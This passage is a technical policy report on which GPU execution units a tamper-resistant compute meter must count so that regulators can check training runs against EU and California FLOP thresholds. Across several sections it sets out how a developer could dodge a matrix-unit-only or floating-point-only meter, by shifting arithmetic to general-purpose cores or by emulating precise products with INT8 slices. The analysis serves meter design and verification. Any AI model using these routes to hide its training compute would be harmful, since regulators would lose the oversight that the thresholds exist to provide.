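# Which execution units an AI accelerator compute meter must cover

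## What does a compute meter count, and which parts of a chip do arithmetic?

A compute meter is a protected counter on an AI chip that reports how much arithmetic the chip has performed. AI chips, also called accelerators, do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The most widely used are graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia, and developers train large models by running thousands of them together for weeks or months. Researchers have proposed building meters into these chips so that a regulator or a foreign government could check the size of a training run without relying on the developer's word.

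### Legal thresholds and what they count

The size of a training run matters because laws now attach duties to it. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider must then notify the Commission. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run.

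The two laws describe an operation differently. The EU law defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. SB 53 does not define an operation, but its threshold is "10^26 integer or floating-point operations", according to the copy of the statute in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

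Neither text limits the count to matrix multiplication, although matrix products make up about 99.8% of the arithmetic in a typical language model's training. Exponentials and single additions are also mathematical operations on floating-point numbers, whichever circuit performs them. Read literally, the EU's word "assignment" also covers copying a number from one place to another, so the EU total would include a good deal of data movement that nobody in the field would call compute.

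The two laws treat integer arithmetic differently. If a developer trained a model entirely in integer arithmetic, a literal reading would count almost none of the operations under the EU definition but all of them under the Californian one.

For now, both totals rest on developers' own figures. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) allows any estimation method that is accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement, and it expects providers to document their assumptions. SB 53's definitions don't specify a method, but the statute requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to those definitions every year from 2027, and to favor definitions that parties other than the developer can verify.

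A meter is one way to provide that kind of verification. Within one country, a cloud company that rents out the chips might do the checking instead. Parties to an international agreement may have no such intermediary that they all trust, which is why *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) puts the measurement into the hardware.

### From one multiplication to a training run

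The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. A floating-point number works like scientific notation: some of its bits hold the digits and others hold an exponent that sets the scale. An integer format has no exponent. Formats also differ in width. FP64 and FP32 use 64 and 32 bits, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and the newest chips support formats as narrow as 4 bits. Narrower numbers are less precise, but they need less memory and smaller circuits, so a chip can process more of them per second. The European Commission tells providers to count all operations equally regardless of precision, so a 4-bit multiplication counts the same as a 64-bit one.

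Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. Engineers call this step a multiply-accumulate, and chips usually carry it out as a single instruction, the fused multiply-add. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, counts this as two operations, as chip makers' specifications usually do, but warns that some profiling software counts it as one. A meter that tallied instructions without fixing this convention could be wrong by a factor of two even if no one tried to evade it.

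A matrix product is a long series of multiply-accumulates. Multiplying a matrix of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns gives a result with M × N entries. Each entry needs K multiplications and about K additions, so the whole product takes about 2 × M × N × K operations. For example, passing a small batch of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), each represented by 8,192 numbers, through one layer's 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix takes 2 × 4,096 × 8,192 × 8,192, or about 550 billion FLOP.

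The usual rule for a whole training run follows from this. The weight matrix holds K × N parameters and the batch holds M tokens, so the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, costs 2 operations per parameter per token. The backward pass then works out how to correct the model, and it needs two more products of about the same size: one gives the error with respect to the weights, the other the error to hand back to the previous layer. That adds 4 operations and makes 6 in all. With P parameters and D tokens,

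C ≈ 6 × P × D.

One of the Commission's worked examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters would cross the EU threshold after roughly 17 trillion tokens. The rule is an approximation for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. It leaves out additions, exponentials and other small operations, as well as the part of the computation per token that grows with the length of the input text. In practice, the accepted shortcut for complying with the AI Act counts little besides matrix arithmetic, although the Act's definition is much wider.

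The Commission's other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U.

Here N is the number of chips, and L is how long they ran, in seconds. H is peak throughput, a chip's theoretical maximum number of operations per second, and U is utilization, the share of that peak the workload achieved. For Nvidia's H100 chip, the Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, which is the rate of the matrix units on 16-bit numbers. Datasheets often list double this figure, which assumes that half of the entries in one matrix are zeros the hardware can skip.

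No training run reaches the peak, because chips wait for data from memory and for results from other chips, and some matrices are the wrong shape to fill the hardware. Epoch AI suggests 30% utilization as a default for large language models and lists runs from several years ago that achieved between 43% and 62%. At 50% utilization, which the Commission assumes in its examples, a single H100 would need about 640 years to perform 10^25 operations, and 10,000 of them would need a little over three weeks.

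An outsider could check the number of chips and the hours against purchase records or cloud bills. Utilization is much harder to check, and an error in it changes the total by the same proportion. A meter on each chip would replace the whole product N × L × H × U with readings that an auditor could add up.

### Inside a streaming multiprocessor

A GPU contains many copies of one building block, which Nvidia calls a streaming multiprocessor. An H100 has 132 of them. Each has four sub-partitions with their own schedulers, and a scheduler issues each instruction for a group of 32 threads at once. A thread is one sequence of calculations, and the 32 threads in a group carry out the same instruction on different data. The scheduler sends each instruction to an execution unit, which is circuitry that handles one class of instruction.

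The Nvidia talk *CUDA Techniques to Maximize Compute and Instruction Throughput* lists the units in one H100 multiprocessor, and Nvidia's *Profiling Guide* describes what each kind does.

| Execution unit | Number per multiprocessor | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix units (tensor cores) | 4 | Multiply small matrices and add the result to another |
| General-purpose cores, 32-bit floating point | 128 | Add, multiply, multiply-add |
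| General-purpose cores, 64-bit floating point | 64 | The same at double precision |
| General-purpose cores, 32-bit integer | 64 | Whole-number arithmetic and logic |
| Special-function units | 16 | Sine, cosine, reciprocal square root; conversion between number types |
| Load/store units | 32 | Move data between registers and memory |

Matrix units are few, but each does far more arithmetic per clock cycle than a general-purpose core. A general-purpose core performs one multiply-accumulate per cycle. The first matrix units, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices and added a third, for a total of 64 multiply-accumulates per cycle (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Later generations handle larger matrices and more number formats. Dividing the H100's peak among its 528 matrix units gives nearly 1.9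 trillion operations per second for each. The H100's general-purpose cores are far slower, even combined.

A training step uses most of these units in turn. In each layer of a Transformer, the design behind most large language models, load/store units bring in weights and inputs from the chip's main memory, with help from the tensor memory accelerator, a circuit that moves whole blocks of a matrix at once. Integer cores calculate memory addresses and count loops. The matrix units multiply inputs by weights and perform nearly all of the operations. Between matrix products, the 32-bit cores add the layer's input back to its output, rescale values and apply simple functions to each entry. Special-function units compute the exponentials that turn attention scores into proportions and the reciprocal square roots that keep values within a steady range. The backward pass repeats the pattern with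 about twice the matrix work. At the end of the step, the 32-bit cores update every parameter using its gradient, a number that indicates which way to adjust it.

The 64-bit cores and the texture units do little or nothing during ordinary training. The 64-bit cores serve scientific simulation, and ordinary training does not need 64-bit precision. The texture units serve graphics, where they fetch stored image values and blend neighboring ones. The blending is a fixed kind of arithmetic, a weighted average.

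Copy engines are outside the multiprocessors. They move data between the GPU's memory and the memory of the host computer or another GPU while the multiprocessors keep calculating. These transfers add nothing to a training run's FLOP count unless one reads the EU's word "assignment" literally.

The hardware is less neatly divided than the table. NVIDIA describes execution in terms of pipelines, some of which are single physical circuits and some of which are groups of circuits. Integer additions and logic run on one pipeline, while integer multiplications run on the pipeline that also handles most 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Some instructions can run on any of several pipelines, and the chip selects one as the program runs. The guide has separate entries for a "Tensor" pipeline and a "Tensor Core" pipeline, each with its own matrix instructions. Load/store units also issue reductions,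 which combine a new value with one already in memory, so a little arithmetic takes place outside the units usually thought of as arithmetic units.

A meter could therefore count at the pipeline or at the instruction, and the two counts would not always match. Matrix instructions are easy to count because each has a fixed shape and a known number of operations. Instructions on the general-purpose cores are harder. A multiply-add across a full group of 32 threads is 64 FLOP, but it is fewer when the program branches and only some of the threads are active.

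A meter can be simpler where execution units share hardware. On the H100's generation of chips, matrix and 64-bit operations go through one shared pipe, according to an answer in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Separate CUDA Core pipeline for FP16 and FP32?*. If so, a counter at that point could cover both. The Next Platform's *Deep Dive Into Nvidia’s “Hopper” GPU Architecture* says that a scheduler can use several types of unit but cannot send work to all of them at once, so their peak rates do not simply add up. The same article says Nvidia deliberately keeps the details of its matrix units obscure. Outsiders would need Nvidia's cooperation to say exactly what a counter covers.

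### Performance counters and secure meters

AI chips already count much of this with performance counters, a standard feature that records memory accesses, floating-point operations and traffic between chips. Programmers use these counters to find out why a program is slow. The user controls the counters and can reset them, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. This is harmless when only the user relies on the counts. A secure meter may record the same quantities, but the user must not be able to alter its value, and it must reset only on agreed occasions, such as a license renewal.

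Much else would have to change before Nvidia's profiling tools could serve as a compute meter. When a programmer asks for many measurements, the profiler runs the same piece of the program several times and gathers some of the figures on each pass. It collects certain metrics by patching the program with extra instructions. According to the manual, engines other than the one under study, such as the copy engines and video encoders, can also disturb the readings for shared memory. These limitations are acceptable for tuning a program in a laboratory, but a meter has to count every operation once, as it happens, for months, on software that its designers have never seen.

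The meter must also keep its total when the power goes off. O'Gara and colleagues propose a monotonic counter, which can go up but never down, with a copy in flash memory. Flash is slow and wears out, so the chip could save the total about once an hour, and a capacitor could hold enough charge to save it once more if someone cut the power. A 64-bit counter that went up by one for each FLOP would overflow after about five hours on an H100 at full speed, so a practical design would count in bigger steps or use a wider register.

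The measurement needs protection as well as the stored number. Petrie and Aarne, who list performance counters as one possible source of FLOP counts, argue that a measurement can be trusted only to the extent that it is made inside a tamper-resistant enclosure and does not depend on parts an attacker could alter. They also propose comparing it with independent evidence such as power consumption, since a cheater would then have to falsify every source consistently.

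O'Gara and colleagues want secure meters to be able to record arithmetic operations, total instructions, tensor core use, and the volume of data moving through memory and off the chip. They list arithmetic and tensor cores separately but do not specify which execution units the arithmetic count must include. A designer who wanted the simplest possible meter could put a counter only on the matrix units.

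What a compute meter leaves out affects how its reading can be used in law. A chip's total is not the legal quantity, because the chip may also have answered users' questions or run evaluations. The total includes even some training work that the Commission lets providers exclude, such as recalculating intermediate results that the software discarded to save memory. If the meter covers every unit that could do the work, its reading is therefore an upper limit on the size of the training run. The developer can produce records to show that the run was smaller.

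If a meter covers only the matrix units, its reading is no longer a ceiling on the training arithmetic, because some of that arithmetic could have run on the general-purpose cores or elsewhere on the chip, on the host computer's processor, or in the network equipment between chips. An undercount of a few percent would fall within the 30% error that the Commission already tolerates, but one as large as the metered total would make the reading nearly worthless as a check on a threshold. The usefulness of a partial meter therefore depends on how much training the uncounted units could do, and how much time and energy that would take.

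## Why would a meter watch only the matrix units, and what could it miss inside them?

Nvidia already runs something close to a matrix-only compute meter on its own machines to save money. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) estimate how much arithmetic a GPU is doing from how often its matrix units are busy and how fast its clock is running. They ignore every other execution unit. Their study is good evidence that a matrix-only meter could be accurate, at least for developers who aren't trying to fool it.

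A review of the company's large internal clusters found that training jobs averaged about 20% utilization over two weeks, below the 35% to 50% that the reviewers considered healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported a utilization figure, because each training program needed its own reporting code. Hardware counters work without that code, so they would appeal to a regulator as well as to the company.

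### Overall FLOP Utilization

Pedersen and colleagues call their metric Overall FLOP Utilization, or OFU:

OFU = TPA × (f ÷ f_max).

TPA, short for tensor pipe activity, is the share of clock cycles in which the matrix units are executing an instruction. The current clock speed is f, and f_max is the highest speed at which the matrix units can run. The formula needs the second factor because a GPU slows its clock when it gets hot or reaches its power limit. During one long matrix multiplication on an H100, the clock varied between about 1,200 and 1,560 MHz. A busy cycle does the same amount of arithmetic at any clock speed, but a slower chip completes fewer cycles per second.

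Suppose an H100's matrix units are busy half the time and its clock averages 1,464 MHz, which is 80% of the 1,830 MHz maximum. OFU is then 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. Multiplying this by the chip's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s gives about 396 trillion FLOP/s, and multiplying that by the running time gives the total FLOP. In effect, OFU measures the utilization term in the Commission's hardware formula, which is the term an outsider finds hardest to check.

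Other parts of an H100 multiprocessor can run at up to 1,980 MHz. A meter that used that number as f_max in this formula, rather than the matrix units' lower maximum, would read about 8% low.

The first test of OFU used matrix products that required an exactly known amount of arithmetic. It ran 500 products of random shapes, for five minutes each, on each of seven combinations of chip and number format. Three combinations used the H100 and four used the GB200, a newer Nvidia product. OFU was usually one or two percentage points too high. The software cuts matrices into fixed-size tiles, fills any incomplete tile with zeros, and has the hardware multiply the zeros too. For well-aligned matrices with at least 4,096 rows and columns, this padding added 2% to 3% to the arithmetic on average, and never more than about 9%. For very small matrices, it could add more than 50%. After correction for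 padding, OFU was within two points of the true figure for at least 95% of the products in every combination.

Padding makes a meter overcount, so its reading would still be an upper limit on the useful arithmetic. Large training runs mostly use large matrices, for which the overcount is small.

The paper also compared OFU with the utilization that training software reported for 608 real training jobs, which used between 8 and 5,888 H100s each. The correlation was only 0.53, where 1 would mean that the two figures rose and fell together perfectly. Much of the disagreement arose because the software estimates arithmetic from a formula for the model's design, and that formula was wrong for 82 jobs. In one of these, the model compressed its data before passing it to specialized subnetworks, but the software counted the work at the uncompressed size, so it reported 54% utilization when OFU was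 26%. Without the 82 jobs, the correlation rose to 0.78.

That is a decent result, but an auditor would want more accuracy. In about one in six of the remaining jobs, the two measures still differed by more than ten percentage points. In the job with the compressed data, fixing the formula lowered the software's figure to 18%, which left the counter's reading nearly 40% above it. Both measures are imperfect, and the comparison can't show which is more accurate.

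A longer run gives better evidence for metering, because a meter has to be right about totals over weeks, not about each moment. Pedersen and colleagues followed about 30 days of training on 6,144 GB200 GPUs. Individual readings of OFU and the software's figure had a correlation of 0.72, but averages for each of the run's 174 jobs had a correlation of 0.977. In another case, the software reported 26% utilization for a video model while OFU was 34%. The program was recalculating intermediate results to save memory, and the counter included this repeated arithmetic but the software's formula didn't. Correcting the formula raised the software's figure to 33%.

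### Where the 99.8% comes from

OFU leaves out everything the general-purpose cores and special-function units do. Pedersen and colleagues call this omission negligible because matrix multiplications make up 99.8% of the operations in a transformer encoder layer, the repeating block that reads text. They took the figure from *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020), a study of why training ran slowly.

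Ivanov and colleagues analyzed one layer of BERT-large, an early Google language model, with batches of eight texts of 512 tokens each. They mapped every calculation in the layer's forward and backward passes, counted the operations, and timed the work on Nvidia's V100, a GPU from 2017.

| Type of operation | Examples | Share of operations | Share of running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix products | Linear layers, most of attention | 99.80% | 61.0% |
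| Normalizations | Softmax, layer normalization | 0.17% | 25.5% |
| Element-by-element operations | Biases, activation functions | 0.03% | 13.5% |

Matrix products make up such a large share of the operations because each entry of a product in this model's linear layers takes at least 2 × 1,024 operations, while adding a bias to that entry takes one. Wider layers would increase that share. Longer inputs would reduce it slightly, since they multiply the number of attention scores, and each score needs an exponential. But each score also accounts for 256 operations in matrix products, so the share couldn't fall very far.

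The 0.2% of operations outside matrix products took 39% of the running time, mostly because the chip was waiting for data from memory. Running time is therefore a poor measure of how much arithmetic the chip did, which is one reason to count operations.

The 99.8% figure describes ordinary training well. It comes from one layer of one old model, but the arithmetic behind it also applies to later Transformers. It is weaker support for a meter, because Ivanov and colleagues sorted operations by type, so a matrix product counts toward the 99.8% whichever circuit performs it. Concluding that the matrix units do 99.8% of the work also requires assuming that software sends them every matrix product. Ordinary software does so because the general-purpose cores are many times slower.

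Nobody running the 608 jobs had a reason to move work off the matrix units. The jobs belonged to an internal research group, and the researchers presumably wanted their results as soon as possible. A developer close to a legal threshold or a treaty limit might accept some delay in exchange for a lower reading, and data from these jobs can't show how much work that developer would move.

A low reading wouldn't expose the developer either, because honest jobs often have low readings. OFU averaged 25% across the 608 jobs. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a robotics model training on 256 H100s, where a debugging option left on by mistake made the chips wait for slow checks that ran through the host processors. Removing it raised OFU by a factor of 2.5. The team could see from OFU that there was a problem, but needed a separate profiling tool to find the cause.

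The paper attributes the large mismatches between OFU and the software's figures to errors in the software. An auditor couldn't safely assume the same if a developer's logs showed much more arithmetic than the meter had recorded in the matrix units. The formula might be wrong, but the missing arithmetic might also have run elsewhere on the chip.

### What a broader set of counters would add

O'Gara and colleagues want secure meters to record several quantities, including matrix unit use. Two of the others, total instructions and data traffic, could help reveal work that had moved to other units.

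The instruction count can help reveal matrix math that a matrix counter misses. One matrix instruction on the V100 performs 8,192 operations, while a multiply-add instruction across a full group of 32 threads performs 64. Computing a matrix product on the general-purpose cores therefore takes about 128 times as many arithmetic instructions, so the instruction count would rise sharply while the matrix counter barely changed. That could show an auditor where to look, but an instruction count can't replace a FLOP count because it counts an address calculation and a matrix multiplication equally.

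The traffic counters would also help, because chips that train a model together must exchange gradients, whichever units calculated them. Heavy traffic between chips whose matrix units are nearly idle would at least call for an explanation.

Some of these counters are already in routine use. NVIDIA's *Profiling* manual, for a tool that monitors data center GPUs, lists separate activity readings for the matrix units and for 64-bit, 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic on the general-purpose cores. Pedersen and colleagues chose to watch only the matrix units. On the T4, an older GPU, the tool can read matrix and 32-bit activity together, but it must take turns sampling the 64-bit and 16-bit readings. An administrator can also pause all collection, and the tool then reports blanks. A compute meter couldn't allow either the turn-taking or the pauses.

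### Number formats and the matrix unit

Even a meter that watches only the matrix units has to cover several kinds of arithmetic. The first matrix units multiplied only 16-bit floating-point (FP16) numbers, and later generations added wider and narrower floating-point formats, as well as integers. The table lists the main formats, the year Nvidia's matrix units first supported each, and each format's peak rate relative to FP16.

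| Format | Year | Peak rate relative to FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 2017 | 1 |
| INT8 (8-bit integer) | 2018 | 2 on the H100 |
| BF16 | 2020 | 1 |
| TF32 | 2020 | ½ |
| FP64 | 2020 | Far lower |
| FP8 | 2022 | 2 |
| FP4 | 2024 | 4 |

TF32 is a shortened version of FP32 that keeps the full range of sizes but fewer digits.

OFU doesn't distinguish between these formats, because it measures how long the matrix units are busy, not what they are multiplying. That is convenient in an efficiency metric but a flaw in a compute meter. In the run on 6,144 GPUs, the team normally trained in a mixture of FP4, FP8 and BF16, but sometimes switched to BF16 alone to track down problems. The chips did about the same number of operations per second either way, but OFU rose with BF16 alone because it keeps the matrix units busy for longer. The Commission counts operations equally at every precision, so the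 higher reading didn't reflect more compute under its rules.

An auditor with only a busy-time reading would have to know the number format or assume the fastest one. On the GB200, assuming FP4 for a BF16 run would still give an upper limit, but one four times the arithmetic actually done.

Counting operations avoids the problem, and Nvidia's profiler can already do it. A reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *How many FLOPs does one tensor_op_hmma instruction do?* lists separate operation counters for matrix work in BF16, FP16, TF32, FP64 and 8-, 4- and 1-bit integers. The counters a user can see depend on the profiler's software version. In another thread, *Tensor Core Flops*, an RTX 3090 owner couldn't find these counters, and the reply showed them in a newer version of the profiler for the same chip family.

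Most of these formats have two more counters, one for sparse mode on and one for off. Sparse mode skips multiplications by zero, which accounts for the doubled peak rates on datasheets. It requires at least two of every four neighboring values in one of the matrices to be zero, as Del Sozzo and colleagues explain. A sparse product of two large matrices has the same nominal size as a dense one, but the chip performs only half of the multiplications. If the law counts operations performed, the skipped multiplications shouldn't count, but multiplications by the zeros that pad an incomplete tile should, because the chip performs them. A meter needs a fixed rule for this, since the wrong one could double or halve its reading for sparse work.

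The counter is safer attached to the multiplying circuits than to the units that control them, because every matrix instruction has to reach the multipliers. The profiling guide lists separate "Tensor" and "Tensor Core" pipelines, which could confuse a designer, but an answer in another forum thread, *What is the different between “SM: Pipe Tc Cycles Active”…*, explains the difference. Nvidia has introduced three families of matrix instruction. In the oldest, one group of 32 threads issues the instruction. The H100 added instructions that four groups issue together, and the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, added a separate control unit that distributes the work. A Blackwell instruction therefore advances two counters, one at the control unit and one at the multipliers. Adding the two would count the work twice, while using only the control unit's counter would miss instructions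 that don't pass through that unit.

### When software changes the format

The hardware doesn't always use the number format that a programmer requests. Most programs leave matrix products to Nvidia's cuBLAS library, which selects among many routines according to the shape of the matrices, the precision and the chip. Pedersen and colleagues found that cuBLAS may handle a TF32 request with a routine that relies heavily on the FP16 pipeline. The two formats can plausibly share hardware because both store a number's digits in ten bits, though they differ in the range of sizes they can represent.

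This makes no difference to a total across all formats, as long as the meter counts operations. It matters to anyone who wants to meter only some formats or judge a workload by the formats it uses. The format in the program's source code may differ from the one the counter records, even when nobody has tried to hide anything.

Emulation takes this much further. A chip can build a precise product out of several coarse ones, much as people do long multiplication on paper. Suppose a circuit can multiply only two-digit whole numbers and the task is 12.34 × 56.78. Scaling both numbers up by 100 gives 1,234 and 5,678, which split into slices of two digits: 12 and 34, and 56 and 78. The circuit then performs four small multiplications:

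- 12 × 56 = 672
- 12 × 78 = 936
- 34 × 56 = 1,904
- 34 × 78 = 2,652

Shifting each result into place and adding gives 6,720,000 + 93,600 + 190,400 + 2,652 = 7,006,652. Dividing by 10,000 to undo the scaling gives 700.6652, the exact answer.

The Ozaki scheme does this with whole matrices. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) divides it into three steps: slice the inputs, multiply the slices without rounding error, and add the results. The upper slices of all the entries form one matrix and the lower slices another, so the matrix units can do the multiplying. According to *Analysis of Floating-Point Matrix Multiplication Computed via Integer Arithmetic* (2025), early versions used FP16 slices, and researchers moved to INT8 once the hardware supported it. In *Performance Enhancement of the Ozaki Scheme on Integer Matrix Multiplication Unit* (2024), every matrix multiplication in the method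 runs on the INT8 hardware, even though the inputs and the result are 64-bit floating-point numbers.

The method is now part of Nvidia's standard software, and the *CUBLAS Library* manual (2026) describes two forms of it. For FP32, the library splits each number into three BF16 pieces and multiplies every piece of one number by every piece of the other, which makes nine products. For FP64, it uses 8-bit integer slices. The number of slices is the number of digit bits plus one, divided by eight and rounded up. With 55 digit bits, a setting Nvidia uses in its benchmarks, each matrix becomes seven slices, and multiplying every pair would take 49 products.

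Emulation is often worthwhile because the matrix units are so fast at low precision. Emulating FP32 is worthwhile only if a chip's BF16 peak is more than nine times its ordinary FP32 peak, as it is on several data center chips. NVIDIA's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS* reports that emulation made the matrix products in a weather-forecasting library 2.4 times as fast and an entire materials science program 1.5 times as fast.

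These gains draw honest work toward the matrix units, which strengthens the case for metering them, but emulation also makes the meter's readings harder to interpret. A layer's matrix product that nominally takes 550 billion FLOP would register as nearly 5 trillion if the library built it from nine BF16 products. The library can also select the method while the program runs. It calculates how many digit bits the numbers in the matrices need and falls back on ordinary FP64 hardware if emulation would need too many. The same code could therefore register as integer matrix work on one set of data and as 64-bit floating-point work on another.

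A newer version of the scheme replaces slices with remainders. To multiply 12 by 13, for example, it could use the remainders after division by 7, 9 and 11. For 12 these are 5, 3 and 1, and for 13 they are 6, 4 and 2. Multiplying each pair and taking remainders again gives 2, 3 and 2, and the only number from 0 to 692 with those remainders is 156. This method needs one small product for each divisor, while the number of products needed for slicing grows with the square of the number of slices. *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) adapts the remainder method to FP8, and *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) builds 64-bit products even from 4-bit numbers. So the width of the numbers passing through a matrix unit is weak evidence of the precision of the final result.

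### What a floating-point counter would miss

Someone drafting a specification from the EU's definition might well ask for a counter of floating-point matrix operations, but that counter would miss all integer work. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that, for large matrices, the speed of calculations built on the Ozaki scheme depends mainly on the speed of the INT8 matrix units. A chip could therefore produce 64-bit floating-point results at full speed while a floating-point counter recorded almost nothing.

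The same trick would be fast enough to use for training, which needs much less precision. By Nvidia's formula, two 8-bit slices hold 15 significant bits, while an FP16 number has 11, including one implicit bit. Splitting each matrix into two slices replaces one FP16 product with four INT8 products. The H100 multiplies INT8 numbers twice as fast as FP16 ones, so as a rough estimate the work would take about twice as long, plus some time for slicing and adding. A large model might not train well this way, because all the entries in a row share one scaling factor and a tiny number next to a huge one would lose digits. But moving the matrix products to the general-purpose cores would slow them down much more.

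A meter can easily leave out integer work by accident. Pedersen and colleagues describe tensor pipe activity as the share of cycles spent on floating-point matrix instructions, but NVIDIA's monitoring manual also counts integer matrix instructions in that reading. By the manual's definition, OFU would register INT8 work, although Pedersen and colleagues used only floating-point formats in their controlled tests. On newer chips, the monitoring tool also offers narrower readings, including one for FP16 and BF16 matrix work and another for INT8, according to the *DCGM Metrics Reference* from the Kempner Institute, an AI research center at Harvard. A meter that used only the FP16 and BF16 reading would miss INT8 work, though it might still be labeled "tensor core activity".

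The gap is smaller on some newer chips, whose designers have cut back INT8 hardware in favor of FP8. Emulation on those chips mostly has to use floating-point formats, which a floating-point counter would record. But the H100 and other chips with fast INT8 hardware will remain in use for years.

Emulation also makes the legal definitions harder to apply. California's threshold counts integer operations, so it includes every slice product. The EU counts mathematical operations "involving floating-point numbers". An emulated product takes in and returns floating-point numbers, but all the multiplications in between are on integers. A lawyer could count 49 slice products as 49 integer operations outside the EU definition, or as a single floating-point operation inside it. A meter that recorded integer and floating-point totals separately would at least give both sides the data they need to make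 their case.

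## How much slower is training on a chip's general-purpose cores?

A developer could evade a meter that counts only matrix-unit arithmetic by running the arithmetic on the general-purpose cores instead. On an H100, these cores have about one-fifteenth of the matrix units' peak throughput, so at peak rates a three-week training run would take most of a year. The slowdown is usually smaller in practice, because training rarely keeps the matrix units busy, and on some consumer cards there could be almost none.

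Training doesn't require matrix units, and Nvidia's GPUs had none before 2017. *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)* (Dally, Keckler and Kirk, 2021) reports that AlexNet, the network that converted computer vision researchers to deep learning in 2012, trained in two weeks on two gaming cards. A modern training run would also work on general-purpose cores, but how long it would take and how much energy it would use are open questions.

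### The throughput ratio

The throughput ratio, r, is the matrix units' peak throughput divided by that of the units that would replace them. Pedersen and colleagues give the figures for an H100. In one clock cycle, the matrix units in one multiprocessor perform 4,096 operations on FP16 numbers. The multiprocessor's 128 general-purpose cores each perform one 32-bit multiply-add, which counts as two operations, for a total of 256. The ratio per cycle is therefore 16 to 1. The comparison is fair because any 16-bit floating-point number fits exactly into the 32-bit format, so an FP32 core can do the same multiplication.

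Per second, the ratio is slightly lower, because the matrix units have the lower top clock speed, 1,830 MHz against 1,980. Over the chip's 132 multiprocessors:

- Matrix units: 132 × 4,096 × 1.83 billion = 989 trillion FLOP/s
- General-purpose cores: 132 × 256 × 1.98 billion = 67 trillion FLOP/s

Dividing the two gives r = 14.8. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet also lists 67 trillion for the general-purpose cores, but its figure of 1,979 trillion for the matrix units assumes sparse mode. Dividing the datasheet figures gives a ratio of about 30, twice the true value for ordinary training.

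Each multiprocessor on the GB200 still has 128 general-purpose cores, but its matrix units perform 8,192 16-bit operations per cycle, so r = 32. Halving the width of the number format doubles r, to 64 for FP8 and 128 for FP4, because the general-purpose cores have no faster mode for these formats.

The table gives peak rates in trillions of FLOP/s, without sparse mode. The V100 figures come from *The Future of Computing*, a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist (Dally, 2019), and the A100 figures come from NVIDIA (2022). The general-purpose figure for the GB200 follows from its core count and clock speed.

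| Chip | Year | Matrix units, 16-bit | General-purpose cores, 32-bit | r at 16 bits | r for the narrowest floating-point format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 15.7 | 8 | 8 (FP16) |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 19.5 | 16 | 16 (FP16) |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 67 | 15 | 30 (FP8) |
| B200, as used in the GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 78 | 32 | 128 (FP4) |

Pedersen and colleagues' claim that the gap has widened with every generation is true if each chip uses its narrowest number format. At 16 bits, the ratio of matrix to general-purpose throughput didn't rise between the A100 and the H100, because Nvidia doubled both the matrix rate and the number of 32-bit cores in each multiprocessor.

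The ratio r for narrow formats is probably still rising. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) compares the B200 with the newer B300 and describes the B300 as oriented toward low precision, partly because it led by 19% in one language-model test. Extra low-precision matrix throughput raises r unless the general-purpose cores speed up too. The same would apply to Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, if its designers gave 4-bit arithmetic the same priority.

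### Packed 16-bit arithmetic

The general-purpose cores can also run faster by packing two 16-bit numbers into a 32-bit circuit and working on both at once. NVIDIA introduced this packed arithmetic with the P100, a 2016 GPU that processes FP16 numbers at twice its FP32 rate.

Nvidia's preliminary H100 specifications also show a doubling, from 60 trillion FLOP/s to 120 trillion. *Accelerating ML Workloads using GPU Tensor Cores* (Hanindhito and John, 2024) gives the later figure as about 134 trillion. Using the general-purpose cores this way would reduce r to 7.4.

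The effect is larger on the A100. Nvidia gives 78 trillion FLOP/s for packed FP16, four times the FP32 rate, which reduces r from 16 to 4. Hanindhito and John list 39 trillion for the same chip, which is probably a mistake. An answer in the Nvidia forum thread *How cuda core compute fp16 data in different nvidia arch?* gives 256 FP16 results per cycle for each A100 multiprocessor. If each result is a multiply-add, the chip's 108 multiprocessors reach Nvidia's 78 trillion FLOP/s at about 1.41 GHz.

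The H100 may not run packed FP16 twice as fast as FP32. Hanindhito and John ran a standard program for measuring peak rates on the chip and recorded 64.6 trillion FLOP/s with packed FP16 and about 64 trillion with FP32. They suggest that the program may not suit the new chip, or that the H100 may run both formats at the same speed, as the related L40S does.

Packed arithmetic is also less accurate. The matrix units multiply FP16 numbers but can add the products in FP32. A packed multiply-add keeps its running total in FP16, which has only 11 significant bits. Once the total reaches 2,048, adding 1 leaves it unchanged, because the next larger FP16 number is 2,050. Each entry in a large matrix product is the sum of thousands of terms, so small terms would be lost. Programmers can reduce the error by moving partial sums into FP32 at intervals, but the extra instructions cancel some of the speedup.

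A developer planning an H100 run on these cores would be wise to assume r = 15, but a meter designer should assume r = 7, because the hardware is capable of that according to the documents and better software might achieve it.

### Export-limited chips and consumer cards
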